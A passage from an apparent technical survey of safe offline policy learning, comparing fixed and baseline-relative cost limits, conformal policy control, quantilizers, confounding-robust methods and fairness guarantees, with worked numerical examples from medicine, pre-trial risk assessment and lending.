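If the baseline's cost is known exactly, a fixed limit d becomes a relative limit with a slack of d − J(baseline), which may be negative. The number of records needed falls by a factor of about eight:

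| Limit d | Records for an even chance, direct test | Records for an even chance, baseline's cost known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 246 | about 30 |
| 0.10 | about 2,220 | about 268 |
| 0.095 | about 8,870 | about 1,070 |

Thirty records contain only about three harms, so the normal bound is unreliable with so few. The saving depends on the baseline having the same harm rate in both datasets. If ten years of counts give a rate of 0.10 but the rate is now 0.11, the bound on the new policy is too low by 0.01.

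Satija and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality for the baseline's part. On 1,000 records, its margin is 0.043, compared with 0.019 for the normal bound. This margin and the slack in S-OPT's theorem together guarantee only that the new policy costs at most about 0.18, the cost of always playing action B. The identity therefore can't give a useful limit when the relative bound is loose.

### When one limit implies the other

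If the baseline's cost is at or below the fixed limit, any policy that meets the relative limit with no slack also meets the fixed one. If the relative limit allows slack ζ, this is guaranteed only when the baseline's cost plus ζ is at or below the fixed limit. If the baseline's cost is at or above the fixed limit, any policy that meets the fixed limit also meets the relative one.

The simulated insulin patient was already well within the 4% goal for low blood sugar, so a policy that met the relative limit would meet the goal too. For a patient at 6%, any policy that met the goal would also meet the relative limit.

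To use either implication, the analyst has to know which side of the limit the baseline is on. Learning this from the logs can take more data than testing the new policy directly. For a limit of 0.11, the direct test has an even chance of passing with about 554 records, while the test of the baseline needs about 2,435. The error probabilities also add. If the claim about the baseline can be wrong with probability 0.02 and the relative certificate with probability 0.03, the resulting fixed certificate can be wrong with probability up to 0.05.

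### Meeting both limits

An operator may want the new policy's cost to be no higher than the baseline's and also below a fixed limit. If the operator knows the baseline's cost, only the lower of the two limits matters. Otherwise, the algorithm can test its one candidate policy against each limit and return it only if it passes both tests.

Each test can use the full δ. A policy that breaks the fixed limit has to pass the fixed-limit test to be returned, which happens with probability at most δ, and the same reasoning applies to the relative limit. Two bounds that are added together cannot each use the full δ, because the total can be wrong if either bound is wrong. H-OPT divides δ among its objectives, which is more cautious than necessary for a single candidate.

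In the two-action example with a fixed limit of 0.12, the new policy needs about 450 records for an even chance of passing both tests. Dividing δ between the tests would raise this to about 590. If the fixed limit is 0.10, the fixed test needs so much more data than the relative test that adding the relative test barely changes the number of records needed.

Galesloot and colleagues combine a fixed safety threshold with improvement over a baseline in problems with many steps. Their algorithm must be told which states are unsafe, which are targets and which moves between states are possible. From the logs, it puts an interval around the probability of each move, extending in each direction by

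√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of times the logs contain that action in that state, and δ_T is the overall failure probability divided by the number of possible moves. For each action, the algorithm then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a target, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards. A "shield" blocks the action if this probability is θ or more.

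The shield also corrects the baseline. In each state, the algorithm takes the probability that the baseline gives to blocked actions and divides it equally among the allowed ones. It then runs SPIBB with the corrected baseline, so the relative guarantee compares the new policy with that baseline, which may earn less reward than the original.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated problems. With little data, the shielded methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Some of this advantage probably comes from knowing the unsafe states and possible moves, since the intervals are very wide when data are scarce. With 800 possible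 moves and a failure probability of 0.1, each of an action's probabilities is still uncertain by ±0.22 after 100 records of that action.

However, θ does not limit the policy's overall risk. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions in a row, each between a harmless action and one that leads to an unsafe state 10% of the time. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the risk is only 10% if the policy chooses harmless actions afterwards. A policy that always takes the risky action reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. In states where no action meets the threshold, their algorithm allows the actions closest to it instead of returning "no solution found".

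### Requiring a reduction

An operator can also require an improvement, such as a cost at least 5% below the baseline's. The difference for each record then becomes (w − 0.95)C, and the new policy in the example needs about 1,000 records for a 50% chance of passing. A direct test against the equivalent fixed limit, 0.095, needs about 8,870 records. If the operator required a 10% reduction, the limit would equal the new policy's true cost, and the policy would pass only about 5% of the time, no matter how many records the logs contained.

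An operator who knows the baseline's cost can simply enter the reduced figure as the limit in the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues.

Mixing a policy with the baseline makes a required cost reduction harder to certify. In the example, a half-and-half mixture lowers cost by exactly 5%, so it would almost never pass a test for a 5% reduction. The baseline can never meet a required reduction, so an algorithm with such a limit must be able to return "no solution found".

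### Conformal Policy Control

The methods above use the numerical value of the baseline's cost. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, starts from a baseline policy that the operator already believes to be safe and calculates how far a new policy may move from it. Conformal methods are statistical methods that use past data to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate.

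The user states a risk tolerance, α, and supplies a baseline whose true expected loss is at most α. The user also supplies a new policy, which may come from any training method. For a cap β, the constrained policy takes each action with probability proportional to

min( new policy's probability, β × baseline's probability )

Suppose that action B in the example earns more reward, so the new policy now plays it 80% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.16. The cap produces policies between this one and the baseline:

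| Cap β | Probability of B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 (the baseline) | 0.10 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.80 (the new policy) | 0.16 |

The cap applies before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. At β = 1, the constrained policy plays B 2.5 times as often as the baseline. This ratio still has a known maximum, which also limits unrecorded costs.

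The algorithm chooses the cap from calibration records that played no part in training the new policy:

1. Start with the smallest cap, at which the constrained policy equals the baseline.
2. Give each record its importance weight under the constrained policy.
3. Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight, w_max, and the worst possible loss, M.
4. Compute the weighted average loss.
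5. Raise the cap and repeat until this average exceeds α, then keep the last cap that passed.

If the recorded losses are L and their weights are w, the average in step 4 is

( Σ wL + w_max × M ) / ( Σ w + w_max )

The imaginary record stands for the next decision, whose loss is still unknown. Searching upwards from the baseline matters because the average can rise above α and then fall back below it, so a larger cap could pass by luck.

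With α = 0.12 and a typical sample of 1,000 records, the algorithm chooses a cap of about 0.62. The resulting policy plays B 38% of the time and costs about 0.118.

### An average guarantee

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the next decision:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, M − α) × ε

This expectation averages over calibration datasets, situations, and actions, so the policy chosen from any one dataset can exceed the limit. In the example, the average cost over many datasets is close to 0.12, but about 44% of the chosen policies have a cost above 0.12. A single-candidate test with δ = 0.05 would typically certify B only up to about 24% of the time, compared with 38% here.

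The same difference appears when harms are rare. To keep even the baseline within a limit of one harm per thousand decisions, the conformal calculation needs at least 999 harmless records, because it always counts the imaginary record as a harm. A 95% certificate needs about 3,000 harmless records. Prinster and colleagues say that neither kind of guarantee is always better. Their guarantee suits an operator who makes many separate deployments and cares about total harm. The high-confidence guarantee is more informative for a single deployment that is hard to reverse.

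The theorem requires the following:

- The baseline's true expected loss is at most α.
- Every loss lies between 0 and M.
- Each policy gives some probability to every action that the others might take.
- The smallest cap passes the calibration check. Users can verify this on their own data, and the algorithm keeps the baseline if it fails.
- Replacing one calibration record changes the chosen cap by a proportion of at most ε on average.

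The last condition matters most when the tolerance is small. In the example, replacing a record changes the cap by about 1% on average, so the theorem guarantees about 0.13 rather than 0.12. If ε were 0.05 and losses were 0 or 1, the theorem would guarantee 0.24 for a tolerance of 0.2, but nearly 0.06 for a tolerance of 0.01.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the records come from several successive policies, computing these weights means summing over every possible ordering of the data. This is impractical, so Prinster and colleagues instead treat the records as draws from a single mixture of the past policies, which is exact if all the records come from the baseline. They also estimate w_max from a sample of actions, so they may miss a rare action with a larger weight.

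### Sampling from the constrained policy

A language model can produce far too many responses for anyone to list them all and rescale their probabilities. Prinster and colleagues avoid this with rejection sampling. The system draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β × baseline's probability / new policy's probability )

If the sampler rejects an action, it draws again. With a cap of 0.67 in the example, it accepts every A and one in six B's. This produces the required 60–40 split and takes an average of three draws per accepted action. The sampler can also draw from the baseline and use a different acceptance rule. That takes an average of two draws in this example and works better when the cap is small.

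This lets the operator limit a finished policy without retraining it, and change the tolerance later by recalibrating. However, each decision takes extra computation, and the system must be able to calculate both policies' probabilities for any action it draws.

One weakness is that the method assumes the baseline is within α but does not use its known cost to reduce noise. For example, the original new policy plays B 10% of the time and costs 0.09. When α is set to the baseline's cost of 0.10, the baseline's estimated cost, including the imaginary record, exceeds α in just over half of all samples. The search begins with the baseline, so in those samples the algorithm keeps it even though the new policy is safer. If the analyst knows that the baseline costs 0.10, a paired test on the same 1,000 records certifies the new policy with high confidence about 94% of the time.

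### The three experiments

Prinster and colleagues' experiment on medical questions tests a related method, which chooses a threshold instead of a policy. The answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, and GPT-4o had split them into separate claims. The method removed claims with confidence scores below the threshold to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. Raising the threshold can increase this share, because it may remove true claims faster than false ones, and the standard conformal method cannot handle a loss that can increase in this way. Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method kept the average share at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

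The second experiment tested policy control in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data points to label next. The datasets described a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual data points as likely to be "infeasible" and allowed an average of 20% infeasible choices. The method stayed within this limit on all three datasets while reducing prediction error, and in some cases it ended with a lower error than the uncontrolled version. Calibration began with only about ten records, so the method sometimes had to be cautious. With ten equally weighted records, two infeasible ones plus the imaginary one already give an average of 27%, which is over the limit.

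In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated protein design task. A sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. The method held the infeasible share near the chosen tolerance over repeated rounds of training. Tolerances above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

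These results support the claim that the cap can control average risk, even when each round's policy affects the next round's data. They are weaker evidence for high-stakes uses, because the constraints in both policy experiments were synthetic and a 60% tolerance makes sense for wasted trials but not for injuries.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines a fixed limit with a trusted policy in a way that does give high confidence. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the trusted policy takes over after that action. The new policy may act only while this total is below the limit d. For example, if d is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the new policy may act when the estimate is 3, but the trusted policy acts instead when the estimate is 4.

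If the algorithm's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all episodes satisfy the cost constraint. The new policy can therefore use only the gap between the trusted policy's cost and the limit. But the algorithm learns while it acts, so its guarantee does not certify a policy from fixed logs alone.

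## What the baseline protects against as a fallback

The baseline can stay in use when no candidate passes, which protects against bad candidates. A new policy can also copy the baseline wherever the logs contain too little data, which protects against gaps in the evidence.

### When no candidate passes

A fixed-limit certificate covers only the policies that an algorithm returns. After "no solution found", something still has to run, and that is usually the baseline. A candidate that breaks the limit passes with probability at most δ, so

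Pr( cost of whatever runs ≤ max(d, J(baseline)) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The baseline in the two-action example costs 0.10. With a limit of 0.12, the bound is 0.12, so a new policy may cause up to 20% more harm than the baseline. With a limit of 0.095, the bound is 0.10, because the baseline is over the limit and may stay in use. The new policy costs 0.09, but with 1,000 test records it passes the 0.095 limit only about 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the operator keeps running the baseline, which exceeds the limit, and the certificate is still valid because the baseline's cost is within the 0.10 bound.

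A relative certificate with no slack keeps the cost of the deployed policy, whether new or the baseline, at or below J(baseline), with the same probability. Requiring candidates to pass both the relative and the fixed test gives the same bound and also keeps the cost of any new policy within d.

If the baseline's cost is over the limit, the operator can choose another fallback, and that fallback's cost then replaces J(baseline) in the bound. A chatbot, for instance, could decline to answer, but a clinic can't simply stop giving insulin. The new fallback's cost may also be hard to estimate if the logs contain no records of its use.

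### Actions that the logs never contain

Copying the baseline in situations with little data gives protection only relative to the baseline. Any harm the baseline causes there continues and counts in full against a fixed limit. In problems with many steps, a new policy may also reach these situations more often than the baseline did.

Many real baselines never vary their actions, so the logs contain no records of the alternatives. From such logs, the copying rule of Laroche and colleagues would return the baseline.

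An analyst has to extrapolate to improve on such a baseline. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) splits a new policy's performance by whether the policy agrees with the old rule. The logs contain the outcomes for cases where the two agree. For the other cases, the analyst has to make an assumption that limits the possible outcomes, and the method uses the worst case that the assumption allows.

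One possible assumption is smoothness. Suppose the old rule flags people with four or more risk points, and 6% of unflagged people with three points cause harm. If the harm rate without a flag can change by at most one percentage point per risk point, then at most 8% of people with five points would cause harm if they were not flagged.

Another possible assumption is additivity. Suppose a rule flags only people who have two risk factors. Without a flag, the harm rate is 5% for people with neither factor, 8% for those with only the first and 9% for those with only the second. If the effects of the factors add, the harm rate without a flag for people with both is 8 + 9 − 5 = 12%. If the logs show a 14% harm rate for these people with a flag, removing the flag is safer. Without the assumption, their harm rate without a flag could be anything from 0% to 100%.

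The logs record the baseline's performance, so its worst case is its actual performance. Given unlimited data, if the assumption holds and the baseline is among the candidates, the policy with the best worst case therefore cannot be worse than the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline takes an action only when a score is 10 or higher, although the action is better at every score. The method lowers the cutoff to 4, which improves performance by 2.5%. A policy chosen with knowledge of the truth would have improved it by 4.2%.

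With limited data, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α − δ, where α is the chance that the estimated bounds are wrong, and it allows a loss of up to

8C × R + 14C × √( ln(1/δ) / n )

Here C is the largest possible gain or loss from one decision, and R measures how easily the candidate policies can fit random noise. With δ = 0.05 and the 1,891 cases in the paper's application, the second term alone is 0.56C. A loss that large would be serious, so the finite-sample theorem offers little reassurance at this sample size.

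### The pre-trial study

The application was the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that advises judges on releasing people before trial. One part flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of committing a new violent crime. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, but the assessment itself followed fixed rules.

Because they also had cases in which the judge did not see the flag, Ben-Michael and colleagues could make assumptions about the effect of showing it instead of about the crime rate, which probably varies more from person to person. They assumed that effects change smoothly with the number of points and used 80% confidence bounds.

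When a violent crime was counted as between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, removing 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the old rule.

This break-even point implies a worst case of roughly one extra violent crime for every eleven flags removed. The guarantee covers a weighted sum of crimes and flags, so it allows more crime in exchange for fewer flags. The change would have failed a zero-slack limit on violent crime alone.

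The rest of the system allowed even less change. When Ben-Michael and colleagues attached the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail, instead of to the flag, they found no safe improvement to the flag rule at any positive confidence level. They also kept the existing table of bail recommendations, because some of the scores they needed to extrapolate from had only two or three cases with the relevant recommendation. They note that their definition of safety concerns average outcomes, so a policy could meet it and still worsen outcomes for a subgroup.

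### Harms that nobody recorded

A test can bound only the costs recorded in the logs. For example, a chatbot developer may have recorded offensive replies but not bad financial advice. Keeping the new policy close to the baseline can limit such unrecorded harms if the developer uses the right measure of closeness.

Let τ be a whole run, meaning the full sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Suppose that no run is more than β times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline. Then for any cost c(τ) that is never negative,

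J(π) = Σ π(τ) × c(τ)

≤ Σ β × baseline(τ) × c(τ) = β × J(baseline)

This holds for every such cost at once, including costs nobody has thought of. It requires no records and has no failure probability, but the analyst must know both policies' action probabilities. The new policy in the two-action example has a largest ratio of 1.125, so it can make any unrecorded harm at most 12.5% more common.

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks a trusted policy's possible actions by estimated reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that choosing from the top 10% can multiply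 the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100.

A quantilizer also gets the most estimated reward that the cap allows. Suppose the baseline chooses among ten replies with equal probability and β is 5. The best policy within the cap gives each of the two highest-scoring replies a probability of 0.5. If all of the baseline's unrecorded harm came from those two replies, that harm would rise exactly fivefold, so nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the harm.

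*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates these results and shows their limits. If the new policy takes an action the baseline never takes, there is no bound on the harm. The result also changes if unrecorded effects can be good as well as bad, because the baseline's harms and benefits may cancel out on average. If the baseline's average net effect is zero and no single effect is better than +0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still suffer a net loss of 0.45. The simple bound therefore applies only to harms, with no benefits subtracted.

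Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using human play as the baseline and a score that rewarded the wrong behaviour. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than algorithms that maximised the score. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players in two games and clearly better in only one, at q = 0.01. The theorem applied only to a pinball simulation, where imitation did best. These are small experiments from 2019, but the results fit the theory, which limits harm but does not guarantee improvement.

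The cap is a multiple of the baseline's harm, which may be unknown. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing AI agents, raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. It also describes the danger that loosening the setting can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Past experience with the baseline provides part of the answer, since people would probably have noticed a common and serious harm, though they may have missed a rare one. *Conformal Policy Control* uses recorded losses to choose its cap, so the cap may be too loose for a more serious harm missing from the records.

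Long runs make the cap much harder to use. If each action's probability can rise by a factor of β at every step, the ratio for a run of T steps can reach β^T.

| Cap at each step | Largest ratio over 20 steps | Largest ratio over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.007 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | about 13,800 |
| 1.5 | about 3,300 | about 4 × 10^17 |

The worst case is a harm that happens only after one particular sequence of actions. A harm that depends only on the first ten actions can grow by a factor of at most β^10. Still, to keep any possible harm from more than doubling over 100 steps, an operator can let action probabilities rise by only about 0.7% at each step.

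Copying based on counts gives no such protection. Suppose the baseline takes an action 1% of the time in some situation, and the logs contain 100,000 records of that situation. About 1,000 of them contain the action, well above a threshold of 10. The new policy is then allowed to take the action every time, which would make any unrecorded harm from it 100 times as common. A ratio cap doesn't depend on the amount of data, but more data loosens a count-based restriction, because the method treats records of known costs as evidence that an action is safe.

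### Hidden reasons for past actions

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows why the baseline acted as it did, apart from chance. But human decision-makers often use information that isn't in the logs. If that information also affects the outcome, statisticians call it an unobserved confounder.

Suppose all patients look the same in the logs, but clinicians can see that half are severely ill. They give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The drug cuts the rate of harm from 40% to 10% in severe cases but raises it from 5% to 20% in mild ones. The harm rate in the logs is then 12% both with and without the drug.

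| Policy | Harm rate estimated from the logs | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide | 12% | 12% |
| Drug for everyone | 12% | 15% |
| Drug for a random half | 12% | 18.75% |
| Drug for no one | 12% | 22.5% |

The estimate for the clinicians is right because it is the average of what happened. The other estimates are wrong, and more data would not correct them. An algorithm that gives the drug to a random half of patients matches the clinicians' recorded behaviour exactly but causes over 50% more harm than they do. The baseline protects patients as a fallback only if the clinicians themselves keep making the decisions.

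The ratio cap also weakens. Giving everyone the drug doubles its recorded probability, from 0.5 to 1, but raises the probability fivefold for mild cases. An unrecorded side effect that occurs only in mild cases would become five times as common.

Hormone replacement therapy is an example of how misleading such data can be. Observational data had suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. When the Women's Health Initiative tested it in a randomised trial, the researchers stopped the treatment early because heart disease had become more common. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy had healthier habits.

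Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use this case to test a method that assumes a limit on the influence of hidden information. The user chooses a number Γ, and the method assumes that

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the treatment) / (odds estimated from the records) ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1, nothing relevant is hidden. In the drug example, the odds are 4 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 4 for mild ones, while the recorded odds are even, so Γ = 4 is enough.

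If W is one divided by a treatment's recorded probability, the true weight of a record must lie between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1). For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights in this range that make the candidate look worst compared with the baseline. It then picks the candidate whose worst case is best. Finding the worst weights is quick because the algorithm just sorts the records by how much they count against the candidate, then gives the highest allowed weight to those above some cutoff and the lowest to the rest.

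In the drug example, W is 2 and the weights range from 1.25 to 5. The harm rate if everyone gets the drug could then be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The clinicians' rate is 12%, so the data are not enough to certify that giving everyone the drug would be no worse.

Kallus and Zhou usually take "treat no one" as the baseline. A different policy produced the logs, so the baseline's cost is uncertain too, and the choice between a relative and an absolute objective matters. Suppose the harm rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30% with a drug and from 5% to 35% without it. Minimising the worst-case harm means giving the drug, because 30% is less than 35%. Minimising the worst-case increase in harm over the baseline means withholding it, because the drug could raise harm from 5% to 30%. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) separates the two objectives and notes that they coincide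 when there is no hidden confounding. They also coincide if the baseline is the clinicians' own behaviour, because its cost is then known apart from sampling error.

If Γ is large enough and the baseline is among the candidates, the method guarantees that the new policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the logs grow. This error term is large in practice. For a yes-or-no cost, with 1,000 records, δ = 0.05 and a probability of at least 0.2 for every treatment, just one part of the term is about 1.6, which is more than the largest possible difference between two policies.

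In the hormone study, Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the randomised trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with a bonus of 0.5 to 1.5 points for treatment to represent its other benefits. They varied the bonus because the best policy depends on it.

With a small bonus, treating no one was probably best. The robust method avoided the harm that ordinary importance weighting caused, but could not improve on the baseline. With a bonus of roughly 0.7 to 1, the robust method improved on the baseline at moderate values of Γ, while ordinary weighting still did harm. With a larger bonus, nearly everyone benefited from treatment, and ordinary weighting did better because the robust method treated too few women. The robust method therefore helped most when treatment suited only some patients. The trial data are real,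 but the bonus is artificial, so the study does not show which patients doctors should treat.

Analysts cannot determine the right value of Γ from the logs. Kallus and Zhou suggest removing each recorded variable in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 appeared safe for hidden confounding up to 1.2, whereas one trained with 1.05 could do much worse than the baseline. This check is sensible, but a hidden variable may matter more than any recorded one, as in the drug example.

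Later work has tightened the bounds. In the drug example, the true weights must average 2 to represent all patients, and this constraint narrows the range for treating everyone from 3–35% to 7.5–30%. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends the tightest possible bounds of this kind to improvement over a baseline. In its simulations, only the new estimator remained robust as hidden confounding grew stronger, and it outperformed the method of Kallus and Zhou.

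## What reliance on the baseline costs

### A harmful baseline

A policy can meet a baseline-relative limit and still cause a great deal of harm, because the limit permits as much harm as the baseline already causes. An algorithm that maximises reward also tends to return a policy that causes as much harm as the limit permits. Suppose that action B in the two-action example earns more reward than A. The baseline plays B 20% of the time and has a harm rate of 10%, while always playing A would have a harm rate of 8%. The baseline earns the most reward of all the policies that meet the relative limit, so the algorithm returns it, even though always playing A would avoid a fifth of the harm. The certificate is valid, but nobody has decided that a harm rate of 10% is acceptable.

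An operator can rule out this result by requiring a lower cost than the baseline's or by adding a fixed limit, but the baseline usually keeps running if no candidate passes.

### Thin data on rare harms

Methods such as SPIBB change the baseline's behaviour only where the logs contain enough records of an action. Serious harms may be concentrated in rare situations, which have the fewest records, so the baseline's responses to those situations change last. The rule even preserves apparent mistakes. If the logs contain an action three times in some state and it led to serious harm each time, SPIBB with a threshold of ten records must keep taking that action as often as the baseline did.

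Satija and colleagues point out that some rarely used actions may also be crucial for finding a better policy. In their sepsis study, a tight deviation budget left the estimated survival score almost unchanged.

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 episodes, and the baseline's usual response ends in serious harm 30% of the time. An alternative would halve that rate, but the baseline tries it in only 2% of these situations. Logs of 100,000 episodes would then contain about 100 of these situations and about two uses of the alternative. A policy that always uses the alternative in this situation would need roughly 940,000 episodes to have an even chance of passing a paired test with the normal bound and δ = 0.05.

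Collecting more ordinary logs is inefficient because they mostly repeat what the baseline already does. The operator could instead choose between the two responses at random in this one situation and leave everything else alone:

| How often the trial uses the alternative | Episodes for an even chance | Extra serious harms if the alternative is harmful 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the baseline) | about 940,000 | none |
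| 10% | about 220,000 | about 3 |
| 50% | about 110,000 | about 8 |

The last column shows the risk. Nobody knows beforehand that the alternative is safer, so the trial runs an uncertified policy in the most dangerous situation. Using the alternative 10% of the time is a reasonable compromise, since it takes twice as many episodes as an even split but limits the possible extra harm to about a third.

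Wienhöft and colleagues concentrate on getting more from existing records because the offline setting rules out further data collection. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies algorithms that do collect new data and rely on a safe baseline to meet a safety requirement in every episode. If the algorithm has to learn that baseline from logs, the baseline's safety is uncertain too. The paper proves that one of its algorithms, StepMix, still meets the requirement with enough logged data, and that a good logging policy reduces the amount needed.

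### Trades between situations

A constraint in every state can block changes that would improve every total. Suppose that two states are equally common and that the algorithm can make one change in each:

| | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | +10 | +0.01 |
| State 2 | −1 | −0.02 |
| Average of both | +4.5 | −0.005 |

Together, the changes raise reward and lower cost. S-OPT, the main algorithm of Satija and colleagues, constrains every objective in every state, so it bars the change in state 1 for raising cost and the change in state 2 for lowering reward. A rule that constrained only cost would allow the change in state 2, but an algorithm that maximises reward would not make that change on its own.

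H-OPT tests totals instead, so it could accept the pair. With no slack on total cost, the policy with the highest reward would make the change in state 2 only half the time. Total cost would then equal the baseline's, and reward would rise by 4.75.

The argument for the stricter rule is that it protects the people in each state. Suppose the states are two kinds of patient. For every hundred patients of each kind, the trade harms one more of the first and two fewer of the second. Patients of the first kind may reasonably object, especially if the reward is the clinic's income. S-OPT's theorem holds from every state, so a patient in any condition can expect to do no worse from then on than under the baseline, up to the slack. The slack is large, so the formal guarantee is weak, but the rule still blocks trades like this one whenever they show up in the estimated model.

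This argument is much weaker if the same people pass through both states. If state 1 is a patient's morning dose and state 2 the evening dose, every patient gains from the trade. Limits often make more sense for groups of people than for states, because what matters is who bears the cost.

### Harm moved between groups

Suppose two groups are equally large and the baseline harms 10% of each. A new policy harms 4% of the first group and 14% of the second. Its average harm rate is 9%, so it meets both a fixed limit of 0.10 and a relative limit with no slack, even though it harms 40% more people in the second group than the baseline does.

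*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood, a certified algorithm that can prevent this in one-step decisions. The user defines what counts as unfair. A bank, for example, could call its decisions unfair if, among applicants who would have repaid a loan, the refusal rates for women and men differ by more than 0.10.

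RobinHood tests a single candidate on held-out logs. It computes a confidence interval for each quantity in the user's definition, dividing the error allowance among them, and combines the intervals by arithmetic. If the refusal rate is between 0.10 and 0.16 for women and between 0.08 and 0.13 for men, the difference is at most 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, and the candidate passes.

Metevier and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns an unfair policy with a probability no higher than a limit the user sets. They tested it on a tutoring system, loan approvals and criminal recidivism data, and its fair policies were competitive with those of other algorithms.

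*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, a later paper by Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), also deals with the gap between groups, in a study of messages that remind patients to pick up prescriptions. Women already picked up more of their prescriptions than men did, and a policy trained to raise the overall rate widened the gap. The paper's proposed method adds a penalty whenever the estimated gap exceeds a threshold, which can be the logging policy's own gap.

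They criticise RobinHood because its search scales poorly to large datasets and its guarantee can make it too conservative. Their theorem shows only that training converges, so it cannot replace the certificate, but their method could supply the candidate for a certified test.

A limit on the gap does not necessarily protect either group. Suppose that the baseline harms 8% of one group and 12% of the other:

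| Policy | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Safer for both groups | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Equal harm | 12% | 12% | none |

Setting the limit at the baseline's gap rules out the policy that is safer for everyone and allows the one that harms more people. Guo and colleagues warn that a large enough penalty on the gap can achieve fairness by explicitly harming one group.

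*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) offers two objectives, limiting the gap and making the worst-off group's outcome as good as possible. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) proves that when one group does worse than the other under either treatment, no policy can both treat the groups alike and give them equal outcomes. It then seeks a policy that is as fair as possible.

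The simplest way to stop harm from moving between groups is to require that no group's cost rise above its present level. The baseline always meets this requirement. An analyst can run the paired test separately on each group's records, using the full δ for each test if there is only one candidate.

The drawback is that testing each group separately takes more data. In the two-action example, one test needs about 610 records for an 80% chance of passing. With ten groups of equal size, the policy has to pass ten tests, and an 80% chance of passing them all takes about 1,320 records per group, or 13,200 in total. If a group makes up only 1% of the population, the full logs would need about 132,000 records to include 1,320 from that group. If the policy copies the baseline for that group, the difference is exactly zero, so the group is protected without needing any records, but it also gets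 no improvement.

These tests work only if someone has named the groups and recorded who belongs to them. A cap on how much any action's probability may rise also covers unrecorded groups, as long as the baseline did not act on hidden information.

### An unknown baseline

Copying the baseline requires knowing what it would do, but people rarely record the probabilities behind their decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimate the baseline's probability of each action in a state as that action's share of the state's records. If a state never appears in the logs, the estimate gives every action the same probability, so copying the baseline there means acting at random.

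The new policy's shortfall against the true baseline has two parts. The first is its shortfall against the estimated baseline, which SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB already bounds by ζ. The second is the difference in performance between the estimated and true baselines. The total slack is

ζ + 2 × R_max / (1 − γ) × √( (3 × S × A + 4 × ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, N is the number of episodes, and δ′ controls the chance of error in the estimated baseline. As before, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′.

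With 50 states, 4 actions, 2,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.78 × R_max / (1 − γ), or 39% of the range of possible values. Reducing it to 5% of the range would take about 122,000 episodes.

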